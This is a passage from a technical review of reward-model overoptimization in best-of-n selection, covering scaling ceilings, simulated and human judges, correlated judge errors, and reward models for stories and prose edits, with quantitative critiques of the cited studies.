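More data also raised the gold scores and weakened the decline, but the coefficients followed no clean trend as the data increased. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and larger proxies did not pass this threshold with much less data than small ones. Repeating the same data barely helped. Averaged over proxy sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass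 over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues also tried a stronger generator, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It gained less from selection because its answers were already better without it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that a better generator does not make heavy selection safer, though they compared only two sizes.

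They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same test loss hold up equally well under selection, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. If that were generally true, a developer could use a held-out test to determine how much selection is safe. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives reason for doubt, though it used proxies to train short-story generators rather than for best-of-n selection. A gold model rated the stories. Training with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs produced better-rated stories than training with a later version of the same proxy that agreed on 82.3%.

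### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues left open how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer: the largest achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that selection may use. Whichever of the two is smaller holds back the gain. A developer with few comparisons gets little from drawing more samples, and one who draws few samples gets little from buying more comparisons.

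They derive this in a simplified world. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. The comparisons cover M pairs, chosen before anyone knows the prompt or the qualities. In this world no method of selection, however clever, can gain more than

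σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof bounds the gain once by K and once by M, and both bounds have a simple intuition.

Selection shifts probability from ordinary responses toward good ones, and because good responses are rare, this shift produces a KL divergence, K. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a divergence of at least g²/2 nats, which is achieved by shifting the whole distribution without changing its shape. A divergence of K nats can therefore raise the mean by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-n with a perfect scorer comes close to this limit. At n = 64, K is 3.17 nats, so the limit is 2.52 standard deviations, and the gain with a perfect scorer is 2.34.

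The argument for M counts responses. M comparisons include at most 2M of them. Because the qualities are independent, the data give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields average quality. Any gain must come from responses that appear in the data and also fit the prompt, and there are about 2pM of these on average. Even someone who knew their exact qualities could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

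Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get within a constant factor of the ceiling by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. Noisy labels don't change the ceiling, and with enough comparisons the noise averages out.

Extra data raises the ceiling slowly because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the amount of data. If every response could answer every prompt (p = 1), a 500-fold increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by 37%. With p = 0.01, the same increase would raise it by 84%. The authors advise letting K grow in step with log(pM). Since K is about log n − 1 for best-of-n, this means raising n roughly in proportion to M.

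The independence assumption is strong because it means that learning one story is good reveals nothing about any other story. A reward model, however, is meant to use people's comparisons of some outputs to judge outputs they have not compared. The number p represents this generalization only crudely. The theory also predicts a ceiling, which levels off and never falls, so it does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The case for the law therefore rests mostly on how well it fits the experiments.

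For that test, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each prompt, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers increased M, the number of pairs, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to select responses at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score across those values.

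They fitted a straight line to these peaks as a function of √log M, and compared the fit with lines in log M, √M and M. For the smallest proxy, the share of variance explained (R²) was 0.992 for √log M, 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The √log M line had an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter one. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, its R² was 0.963 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.951 for the smallest, where log M fitted slightly better (0.954).

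These fits rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker evidence for the exact formula, because each line has two free coefficients fitted to only ten points, and log M is almost a linear function of √log M over this range. The √log M formula fit better by a statistically significant margin for the larger proxies, but not for the smallest. Training used only two prompts at the smallest M and 1,000 at the largest, so part of the growth may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The fits also describe only the height of the peak, so they do not test the advice about where to set n. The researchers used gold scores to find each peak, and a developer without a gold model would need human ratings instead.

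Only 8 of the 128 test prompts asked for creative writing. Aouad and colleagues closely examined the gold scores for just one of these, and found a distribution with a long lower tail and a short upper one. It had fewer exceptionally good responses than a normal distribution would, so selection could improve the results less. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### People and simulated judges on the same kind of curve

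*AlpacaFarm* compared human judges with simulated ones. The simulated judges were existing language models instructed to choose the better of two answers, so they needed no training as reward models, and they cost about a fiftieth as much as crowdworkers. In each of three runs, one kind of judge labeled about 10,000 pairs of answers, a reward model learned from those labels, and the same kind of judge then compared the optimized answers with those of a fixed reference model. The optimization methods included best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples and reinforcement learning.

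The judges in the three runs were crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a deliberately inconsistent simulation. The simulation chose at random among 13 combinations of model and prompt, and for the training labels it also reversed a quarter of the verdicts.

Win rates judged by crowdworkers rose and then fell as optimization grew stronger, and the inconsistent simulation reproduced this pattern. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not decline, and best-of-1,024 scored much higher than reinforcement learning, although crowdworkers preferred reinforcement learning. A researcher who relied on that prompt alone would have greatly overestimated how strong selection could get before crowdworkers' win rates fell.

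GPT-4's rate of agreement with people did not predict this. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time. But GPT-4 was more consistent. One of its judgments differed from the majority of three others it made only 10% of the time, while one person's judgment differed from the majority of three other people's 35% of the time.

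In further best-of-n tests, the decline came mainly from the reversed labels. Win rates kept rising with n when the team used the 13 judges without reversals, but a decline appeared when it used GPT-4 with reversals. The team tried reversal rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%. The lowest rate that caused a decline was 25%, at which the best n was around 16.

Label noise damages the reward model. A label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries about 19% of the information in a reliable one, so 10,000 of them are about as informative as 1,900 reliable ones. In that respect, noise acts like a shortage of data. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) limited the training data of their reward model in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, and found that scores from a public reward model, used as the gold standard, declined beyond n = 32.

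A decline can also occur without noise. The gold labels of Gao and colleagues were perfectly consistent, and their curves still turned down, probably because most of their proxies were much smaller than the gold model they were trained to imitate. Together, these results suggest that the peak will tend to occur at a larger n with consistent gold labels than in the same experiment with labels from people. Reversing labels at random corrects for this only roughly, because it affects obvious choices as often as close ones, while people disagree most about close ones. Some of their disagreement also reflects lasting differences in taste, which random reversals don't reproduce.

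*AlpacaFarm* does not make clear how far the crowdworkers' win rate fell. One table lists a human win rate of 51% for best-of-16, and another lists 50.7% for best-of-1,024, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Either the win rate barely fell between 16 and 1,024 samples, or the tables report the same result under different labels. The human data are therefore better evidence of a decline under optimization in general than of any particular best n for selection.

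### Errors that the gold model and its proxy share

Comparing a proxy with a gold model reveals only the proxy's errors that the gold model does not share. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Overoptimization can come from a gap between the proxy and the labels, which their experiment measures, or from a gap between the labels and what people want, which it leaves out. They add that results with a gold model might not hold for people because reward models tend to resemble one another.

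The proxies could resemble the gold model for many reasons. In one experiment, all of these models were versions of GPT-3 with the same pretraining, and the proxies were trained to judge quality solely from the gold model's judgments. Raychev and colleagues also used a single model family for the gold model, the proxies and the story generators. Aouad and colleagues used a better design in this respect, with a gold model from a different family than their proxies.

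If both models share an error, the gold score can keep rising after quality for people has started to fall. The gold curve from the table above, d(1 − 0.25d), peaks at n = 147. Suppose that selection also favors a flaw that both models miss, such as padding, and that this flaw lowers quality for people by 0.1d². The curve for people is then d(1 − 0.35d), which peaks at n of about 20 with a gain of 0.71 and drops to 0.60 by n = 147. The gold curve would not show this drop, and neither would the curve from a larger gold model that missed the same flaw.

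The gold model can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it selected "A sponge", the right answer, which the gold model scored at 0.48. At n = 30,000 it selected an answer about potholes and the damage they do to passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The experiment therefore counts the wrong answer as an improvement. Strong selection produces unusual text, and neither the proxy nor the gold model has special training on such text.

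A falling gold curve shows that the proxy failed to reproduce the judgments of a similar model, even with clean labels, which is an easier task than learning the preferences of many people. The decline is therefore a serious warning, although it does not prove that people would like the outputs less. A rising curve is much less reassuring, because an error shared by the proxy and the gold model would also produce one.

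Taste is another difficulty because people tire, lose interest in a phrase they have read too often and disagree about what makes a story good, while a gold model gives the same text the same score every time. The 32-billion-parameter gold model of Raychev and colleagues was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories and matched the vote order on 79% of unseen pairs. In one of their settings, 94% of the stories from the generator's top-rated stage began with the same line. The gold model scored each pair of stories separately, so this repetition did not lower the generator's scores. A person who read twenty of the stories would notice it at once, although a crowdworker who judged a single pair might not.

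Raychev and colleagues' main result also shows how much can depend on the choice of gold model. Some of their proxies gave an immediate verdict and others reasoned first. The immediate proxies trained the better story generator in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by a gold model that also gave immediate verdicts. When a different, larger model judged outputs from two of the settings, it preferred those trained with immediate proxies on 42 of 80 prompts, or about half. Raychev and colleagues suggest that part of the advantage may arise because the gold model resembles those proxies, but they say their data cannot show whether it does.

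Simulated judges share some preferences with people. In *AlpacaFarm*, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated judges 64%, and both favored answers with lists. Best-of-16 roughly doubled the average answer length, from 278 characters to 570. If any of the added length was padding, neither people nor the simulated judges could be relied on to penalize it.

Using several models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are highly accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and concluded that they carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for k equally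 correlated judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), gives the same figure for r = 0.21, and implies that no number of such judges could carry more information than 4.8 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. It tested them mainly on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human annotations per item, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two different kinds of automated judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Averaging several reward models to make selection safer has the same limit, because it removes only the errors that the models do not share.

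## Short stories chosen by models trained on reader votes

Stories are a hard case for best-of-n because readers disagree about them and no gold model can replace the readers. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on votes from Reddit, and it predicted the voters' favorite in 78% of unseen pairs. They then used it to rank 64 new machine-written stories per prompt. Paid readers preferred its top choice to its bottom choice only 56.4% of the time.

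### Turning upvotes into preferences

On the forum r/WritingPrompts, one user posts a premise, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. The forum holds over a million stories and provides plenty of votes for free. But a story's vote count also depends on when it appeared, how many people saw it and who wrote it. Fein and colleagues filtered the data to reduce some of these influences.

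The researchers dropped stories that had fewer than 10 upvotes or were very short or very long. They then paired stories and kept a pair only if the vote counts differed by at least 25% and the more popular story was posted later. Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so a later story with more votes was more popular despite having less time.

The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a reward model could have done fairly well just by counting words. The team grouped the pairs by difference in length and removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common. This left 43,827 training pairs of stories posted before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs of later stories.

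To check the filters, the team trained a small reward model on looser data. With 395,000 pairs and no rule about posting time, its accuracy leveled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that followed the posting-time rule but were not balanced for length, it reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. Both results were worse than with the 43,827 filtered pairs, though the test somewhat favors the filtered data because the test pairs had passed through the same filters.

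The labels are still noisy. For example, a story with 14 upvotes is labeled better than one with 10. If voters liked both stories equally and each of the 24 votes was equally likely to go to either, a split at least this uneven would occur 54% of the time.

The votes also reflect the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a surprising joke, while losers often felt dry or confusing. Bad grammar was rarely the main problem. In a separate analysis, a simple model using 32 automatically discovered features picked the winner 61% of the time. Characters' inner thoughts, witty dialogue, and a story's references to itself as a story raised its chance of being picked, and long passages of world-building lowered it.

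The best reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reached 78% accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose language model the team tried as a judge, reached 73%. If the test pairs were random, 78% would imply a correlation of about 0.77 between the reward model's score and the votes. The 78% accuracy overstates how well the model would predict one reader's choice between two ordinary stories, because the filters removed close calls and each label adds up many readers' votes, which averages out much of their disagreement.

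### The best and the worst of 64 stories

For the human study, Fein and colleagues took 40 prompts from LitBench and generated 64 stories for each with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked the stories. For each prompt, crowdworkers then compared the story it ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. The 46 crowdworkers were from the United States and Britain, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair. They chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time.

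In the preprint, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) gave the figures as 57% and 41%. Leaving out the missing 2% would raise 57% only to 58%, which does not explain the later figure, though the difference is small. They also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language-model judge, agreed with the crowdworkers only at chance level. If Claude judged the same pairs, the comparison favored the reward model, because the pairs were the two stories that the reward model scored furthest apart, and Claude may have found little difference between them.

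Fein and colleagues take the result as confirmation that their reward model works on new stories, but the confirmation is weak because best against worst is the easiest of the usual comparisons. Using two generators may have made it easier still. If readers prefer one generator's stories, a scorer could do better than chance just by recognizing which generator wrote each story.

### The correlation that 56.4% implies

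The Gaussian model shows how low this figure is. The highest and lowest scores among 64 stories lie about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average. Earlier, the model assumed that people always choose the output they value more. Here it helps to separate a story's quality, meaning the value that readers share, from rater noise, which covers everything else that affects one reader's choice, such as personal taste, mood or inattention. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality, and let σ be the size of the rater noise for one story, relative to the spread of quality among the 64 stories. Then

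agreement ≈ Φ( 4.7ρ / √(2(1 − ρ²) + 2σ² + 0.4ρ²) ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The numerator is the expected difference in quality between the two stories. Under the root, the first term covers stories that are better or worse than their scores suggest, the second covers rater noise, and the third covers variation in the score gap itself.

If ρ = 0.5 and rater noise is as large as the spread in quality (σ = 1), two readers agree on two thirds of random pairs, about as often as the labelers in Stiennon et al. did on news summaries. The formula then gives Φ(2.34/1.90), or 89% agreement with the reward model. For agreement to be 56.4%, ρ would have to be about 0.07.

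With a correlation this low, the reward model would agree with a reader on 51.5% of random pairs from the same pool, and a reader would prefer its top pick of 64 stories to a random one only 53% of the time. The estimate is quite uncertain because the study used 40 prompts, but even a true agreement rate of 65% would put ρ at only 0.16.

The table shows how the answer changes with rater noise.

| Rater noise (σ) | How often two readers agree on a random pair | Expected agreement with the reward model if ρ = 0.5 | ρ implied by 56.4% |
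|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 67% | 89% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 56% | 78% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 53% | 70% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 51% | 63% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 50.3% | 57% | 0.49 |

With ρ = 0.5, noise alone could explain the result only if the noise were about ten times as large as the spread in quality. Readers would then have almost no shared opinion about which of two random stories is better.

Near-identical stories have the same effect as noisy readers, because σ is the ratio of reader noise to the spread in story quality. If the spread shrinks to a tenth and the readers stay the same, σ rises from 1 to 10. The spread may not have to shrink that much, because ρ also falls if the reward model's errors stay the same size. Starting from ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, cutting the spread to 30% lowers ρ to 0.17 and raises σ to 3.3, which is enough to lower agreement to about 56%.

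### Sixteen stories ranked in full

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *StoryAlign* when selecting among 16 stories. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models, StoryReward-Qwen and StoryReward-Llama, on about 100,000 story pairs. Only about 6,000 pairs came from reader numbers, on the Chinese site Douban. In about 30,000, the preferred story was a human original and the rejected one was a language model's rewrite of it. In most of the others, language models wrote both stories. StoryReward was therefore trained on far more machine-written text than LitBench's reward model was.

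An early version of StoryReward was trained on pairs of story continuations, one written by a human and one by a machine, with the human one always labeled better. On a test with four candidate stories, it chose correctly less than 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Xia and colleagues suspect that it had learned superficial differences between human and machine language rather than what makes a story good.

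For the best-of-16 test, Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two people independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Each reward model then picked one story per premise. When two reward models picked different stories, the model whose story people had ranked higher won. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties (both picked the same story) and losses for StoryReward.

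| Opponent | StoryReward-Qwen (win / tie / loss) | StoryReward-Llama (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 69 / 9 / 22 | 63 / 9 / 28 |
| GRM, 8B | 68 / 6 / 26 | 65 / 5 / 31 |
| QRM, 8B | 75 / 11 / 14 | 75 / 5 / 20 |
| Skywork, 8B | 69 / 9 / 22 | 68 / 5 / 28 |
| Skywork, 27B | 72 / 3 / 25 | 68 / 3 / 29 |

Excluding ties, StoryReward-Qwen won 76% of the time and StoryReward-Llama 71%. These figures are hard to turn into a gain from selection because Xia and colleagues compared reward models only with one another, not with a random pick. An opponent worse than random would make StoryReward look better than it is.

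The tie rates in the table average 6.5%, close to the 6.25% expected if two models each picked one of 16 stories at random. If StoryReward and its opponents were all good at finding the best story, they would choose the same one more often, so the opponents' picks may have been close to random. In the Gaussian model, a scorer with ρ = 0.5 beats a random choice from the other 15 stories about 76% of the time, so StoryReward-Qwen's correlation with the human ranking could be around 0.5, about seven times the LitBench estimate with σ = 1.

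A random pick has an average rank of 8.5 out of 16 in the human rankings. Comparing this with the average rank of StoryReward's picks would show how much selection helped, without any new judgments.

Researchers could also calculate agreement for every n up to 16 by applying WebGPT's pooled method to the same rankings, with human ranks in place of validation scores. At each n, they could compute how often people prefer the story the model ranks highest to the one it ranks lowest, and compare this with the LitBench figure. The curve would be rough with only 100 premises, but it would show whether the benefit of selection was still growing at n = 16. LitBench's human study used only n = 64, so it cannot show whether agreement would have been higher with fewer stories.

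StoryReward's preference for uneven sentence lengths could become a problem at larger n. On the four-candidate test, kurtosis, a measure of how often very short or very long sentences occur, was about 12% higher in the stories StoryReward-Qwen chose than in the correct answers. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model treats uneven sentences as a sign of quality because it learned from human stories. With more candidates, it could choose stories with even more uneven sentence lengths.

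### Reward models on competent writing

General-purpose reward models do poorly on writing when neither text has obvious mistakes. To test this, Ying, Li and colleagues built WritingPreferenceBench, described in *Beyond Correctness* (2026). It contains 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from fiction and poetry to advertising and product manuals. The team removed texts that had serious grammatical or factual errors or ignored the request, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The team kept a pair only if the scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text. The annotators saw clear differences between the English texts, with the preferred ones averaging 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6.

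Four typical reward models, which give each text a single score, chose the preferred text only 52.7% of the time on average. The best reward models reach 95% on a standard test that emphasizes safety, factual errors and following instructions.

The scores behind the average vary widely. One of the four reached 62.6% in English, well above chance for 1,200 pairs. On English fiction, the scores ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%. Two quite different models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error, but leaving one of them out would raise the overall average by less than a point.

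A generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses, had the best result in English, at 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging creative quality may require such reasoning. But the two other generative reward models they tested reached only 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and general-purpose language models with strong reasoning did no better than those without it.

Length may also have helped the winner. Ying and colleagues tried to match the texts for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, which would favor a judge that likes long texts. The medians were closer, at 962 and 792. This difference in length makes the 81.8% less impressive. It also makes the 52.7% more worrying, because many reward models favor length and these four still did little better than chance.

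In LitBench, a generative reward model trained to name the better story directly was almost as accurate as the best scoring model, but its accuracy fell to 72% when it was trained to explain its choice first. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible reason in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They studied which texts people reward in seven fields, using data that included upvotes on r/WritingPrompts. Criteria that could be put into words or code captured at least 85% of the preference in law, journalism, mathematics and coding, but only 61 to 85% in creative writing, humor and peer review. Community votes were harder to put into words than the choices of editors or prize juries. A model that reasons in words may therefore miss part of what Reddit's voters like.

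### Machine text, similar stories and different readers

LitBench's reward model was trained on stories by people and then used to judge stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A confusing plot or a flat ending may distinguish bad stories from good ones on Reddit but be of little use for comparing stories by a fluent language model. The same reward model scored within four points of chance on four of five other writing tests, which consist largely of machine-written text and expert edits of it. StoryReward, which was trained on many machine-written stories, did much better on new machine-written stories.

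This cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no special training on Reddit stories, also fell from 73% to chance. General-purpose reward models, which learn largely from chatbot answers, still failed on the machine-written texts of WritingPreferenceBench.

Another possibility is that the 64 stories were too similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had language models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They compared the answers on a similarity scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

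Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Even when two answers had clearly different ideas, their similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20 to 32% of pairs. But Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. In Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues' own data, 80.5% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river.

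Neither study measured how much the stories varied in quality, which is what matters for selection. Two stories with the same plot can differ greatly in how well they are told. The results on WritingPreferenceBench suggest a narrower version of the explanation, that the stories may have differed too little in the things reward models detect well, such as plain mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B is weaker at writing than GPT-4.1, so its stories may have varied more in basic competence, which would have made selection easier for StoryReward.

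Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modeled the preferences of 101 people who had rated 1,471 human and machine-written stories. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, cared more about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings per answer and found that raters often disagreed. Reward models matched the average rating less closely when raters disagreed or when answers were similar in quality.

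Personal differences of this kind act as rater noise, and the table shows that they would have to be enormous to explain the result alone. A difference between the two groups of readers would lower ρ directly. Reddit voters choose which prompts to read and can stop whenever they like, while crowdworkers are paid to read whatever they get. But for a group difference alone to reduce ρ from 0.5 to 0.07, the tastes shared within each group would have to correlate at only 0.14 between the groups, which seems too low when both are made up mainly of ordinary readers.

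A combination of effects is more plausible because none of them would have to be extreme. If the spread in quality among the 64 stories were half what the starting values assume, ρ would fall from 0.5 to 0.28, σ would rise from 1 to 2, and agreement would fall from 89% to 66%. If the change from human to machine text and the change of readers then reduced ρ further, to 0.11, agreement would be about 56%. The change of text has the most direct evidence, but how much each effect contributed cannot be determined from the published percentages.

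The votes on each of the 40 pairs could help narrow down the explanation. Suppose 11 people judged each pair. If readers could barely tell the stories apart, most votes would be close, and only about 9% of pairs would split 9 to 2 or more unevenly. If readers shared clear preferences that the reward model failed to predict (σ = 1 and ρ = 0.07), about half of the pairs would split that unevenly, some in favor of the story the model ranked highest and some in favor of the one it ranked lowest. In that case, a better reward model could make selection work. If nearly all the votes were close, even a perfect reward model would gain little by selecting from these 64 stories, and developers would do better to make the candidates more varied.

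## Paragraph edits chosen by a model trained on professional writers

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on professional writers' edits and used it to choose among 20 rewrites of a paragraph. An edit is more precise evidence of preference than a reader's vote between two stories, because the two versions of the text differ only where the writer saw something to improve, while two stories differ in many ways. Experienced writers clearly preferred the model's choices, whereas LitBench's crowdworkers had barely preferred the best of 64 stories to the worst. However, the study tested only one value of n, and the same model predicts some other readers' preferences no better than chance.

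### How edits became a reward model

The edits come from an earlier paper by the same authors, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). They took paragraphs from The New Yorker, The New York Times and an advice column, had GPT-4o turn each into a writing instruction, and gave these to three language models. Eight writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing edited 200 of the resulting paragraphs and named each fault in their own words. The researchers grouped the faults into seven categories: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. In a larger round of 8,035 edits, writers filed only 10 under "other". They also rated the unedited and edited versions of each paragraph from 1 to 10.

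The resulting dataset, LAMP, has 1,282 pairs, and Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on 1,000 of them. Each pair supplied four training examples. In two, the model had to rate a single paragraph. In the other two, it had to pick the better paragraph, with the pair shown once in each order and the edited version always counted as correct. Because the model was trained to predict the writers' ratings, a WQRM score is meaningful on its own, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. The writers may have rated the edited versions too highly, since they were grading their own work.

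WQRM is sensitive to small changes. When the researchers applied a writer's edits to a paragraph one at a time, each edit raised the median score by 0.2. This sensitivity is useful for choosing among similar rewrites, but strong selection could then favor the most heavily edited candidate, whether or not it needed the edits.

### A choice among 20 rewrites

For the human study, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote 50 first drafts of literary fiction, nonfiction or product marketing. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on the LAMP edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. To make a revision, the model listed weak phrases, proposed a replacement for each and inserted the replacements into the text. WQRM scored every revision.

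Nine writers recruited through MFA programs ranked sets containing the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit with the highest score. Three writers ranked each set. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26.

In one set, about a novelist and his father, WQRM scored the draft 3.30, the random edit 4.43 and the selected edit 6.84, and the writers ranked them in the same order. The draft ends by comparing the father's belief in his son to a compass. The random edit keeps this comparison, while the selected edit drops it and is about a third shorter than the draft.

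The ranks can be converted to approximate win rates. A rank of 1.58 means that, on average, 0.58 of the two rival texts ranked above the selected edit, so it won about 71% of its comparisons. Its win rate against the random edit is less certain. On average, 1.09 texts ranked above the random edit, so the selected edit's and the draft's win rates against it add up to about 109%. If the draft beat the random edit 40 to 50% of the time, the selected edit did so 59 to 69% of the time.

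Before the comparison, the researchers discarded every edit that WQRM scored below the draft. This filter doesn't change which edit scores highest, so it doesn't bias the comparison between the selected edit and the draft. But the random edit is drawn from the remaining edits, which are better on average than the full set, so the win rate against it understates the gain from selection. In the Gaussian model with ρ = 0.5, the best of 20 candidates beats a random one about 76% of the time. If a filter first removes the lower-scoring half, that figure falls to about two thirds, which is within the range estimated above.

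The filter also gives the random edit an advantage over the draft, but the random edit ranked only 0.17 places higher. Editing without selection may therefore have improved the drafts very little, and most of the improvement seems to have come from choosing among the edits.

The selected edit had the best average rank in all three kinds of writing and for both language models. Its lead was larger in fiction than in nonfiction, and larger for GPT-4o than for Llama. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the result was weaker for Llama because WQRM's training data contained no Llama text. That conflicts with *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, which reports that Llama 3.1 70B wrote a third of the paragraphs.

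### What a lead in score is worth

Because of the filter, WQRM ranked the selected edit first and the draft last in every set. Individual writers agreed with its order for 66% of pairs overall, and they agreed more often when the two scores were further apart. They preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores differed by 0.5 or less, 72% when the gap was above 1, and 80% when it was above 3.

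A large score gap is therefore good evidence that a writer will prefer the higher-scoring text, but a small gap is almost no evidence. The 80% agreement may somewhat overstate how well WQRM judges edits, because the largest gaps probably come mostly from pairs of a selected edit and an unedited draft. If writers generally prefer edited prose, agreement on those pairs would be higher even if WQRM could not tell a good edit from a mediocre one.

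The result matters for larger n because the best candidates' scores are close together. Suppose the scores of one draft's candidates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point.

| n | Top score's average lead over a typical candidate | Top score's average lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.38 |
| 2,048 | 3.44 | 0.28 |

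From n = 20 on, WQRM's top candidate leads the runner-up by less than half a point on average, and at gaps that small writers agreed with WQRM only 55% of the time. Its choice between the top two is therefore close to chance, although both are probably much better than a typical candidate. Going from 20 candidates to 64 raises the expected top score by about half a point. At that gap, a writer would prefer the new winner to the old one only slightly more than half the time, and the larger selection takes more than three times as much computing. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes about 400 judgments, and the whole study collected 300 rankings.

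These estimates assume that a lead in score means the same thing at higher scores. The writers saw only the winners of best-of-20, so their judgments don't show whether the highest-scoring text of 2,048 is really better or scores high because of an error in the model.

For the same reason, the study cannot locate a peak. Suppose selection at n = 20 improved quality by half a standard deviation. Many pairs of α and β in Gao and colleagues' formula, d(α − βd), give exactly this gain. With β = 0.3, the peak is at n = 14, so 20 candidates would already be too many. With β = 0.2 it is at 33, with β = 0.1 it is at about 1,200, and with β = 0 there is no peak. Asking writers to rank all 20 edits of some drafts would give the curve up to n = 20, but they would have to read about 4,000 words per draft.

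### Whose preferences the score matches

Chakrabarty and colleagues also built a benchmark from five sets of paired texts. WQRM averages 74.3% on it, while guessing would score 50%. Fein and colleagues later ran LitBench's reward model on the same five sets.

| Test set | What each pair contains | WQRM | LitBench's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | A published author's paragraph and a language model's version of it | 99.8% | 50.2% |
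| Art or Artifice | Two stories, from The New Yorker or a language model | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| LAMP-test | Two versions of a machine-written paragraph, at least one of them edited | 72.6% | 47.8% |
| Style Mimic | An award-winning author's paragraph and an MFA student's imitation | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | Two chatbot answers to a creative request, judged by the site's users | 51.0% | 53.8% |

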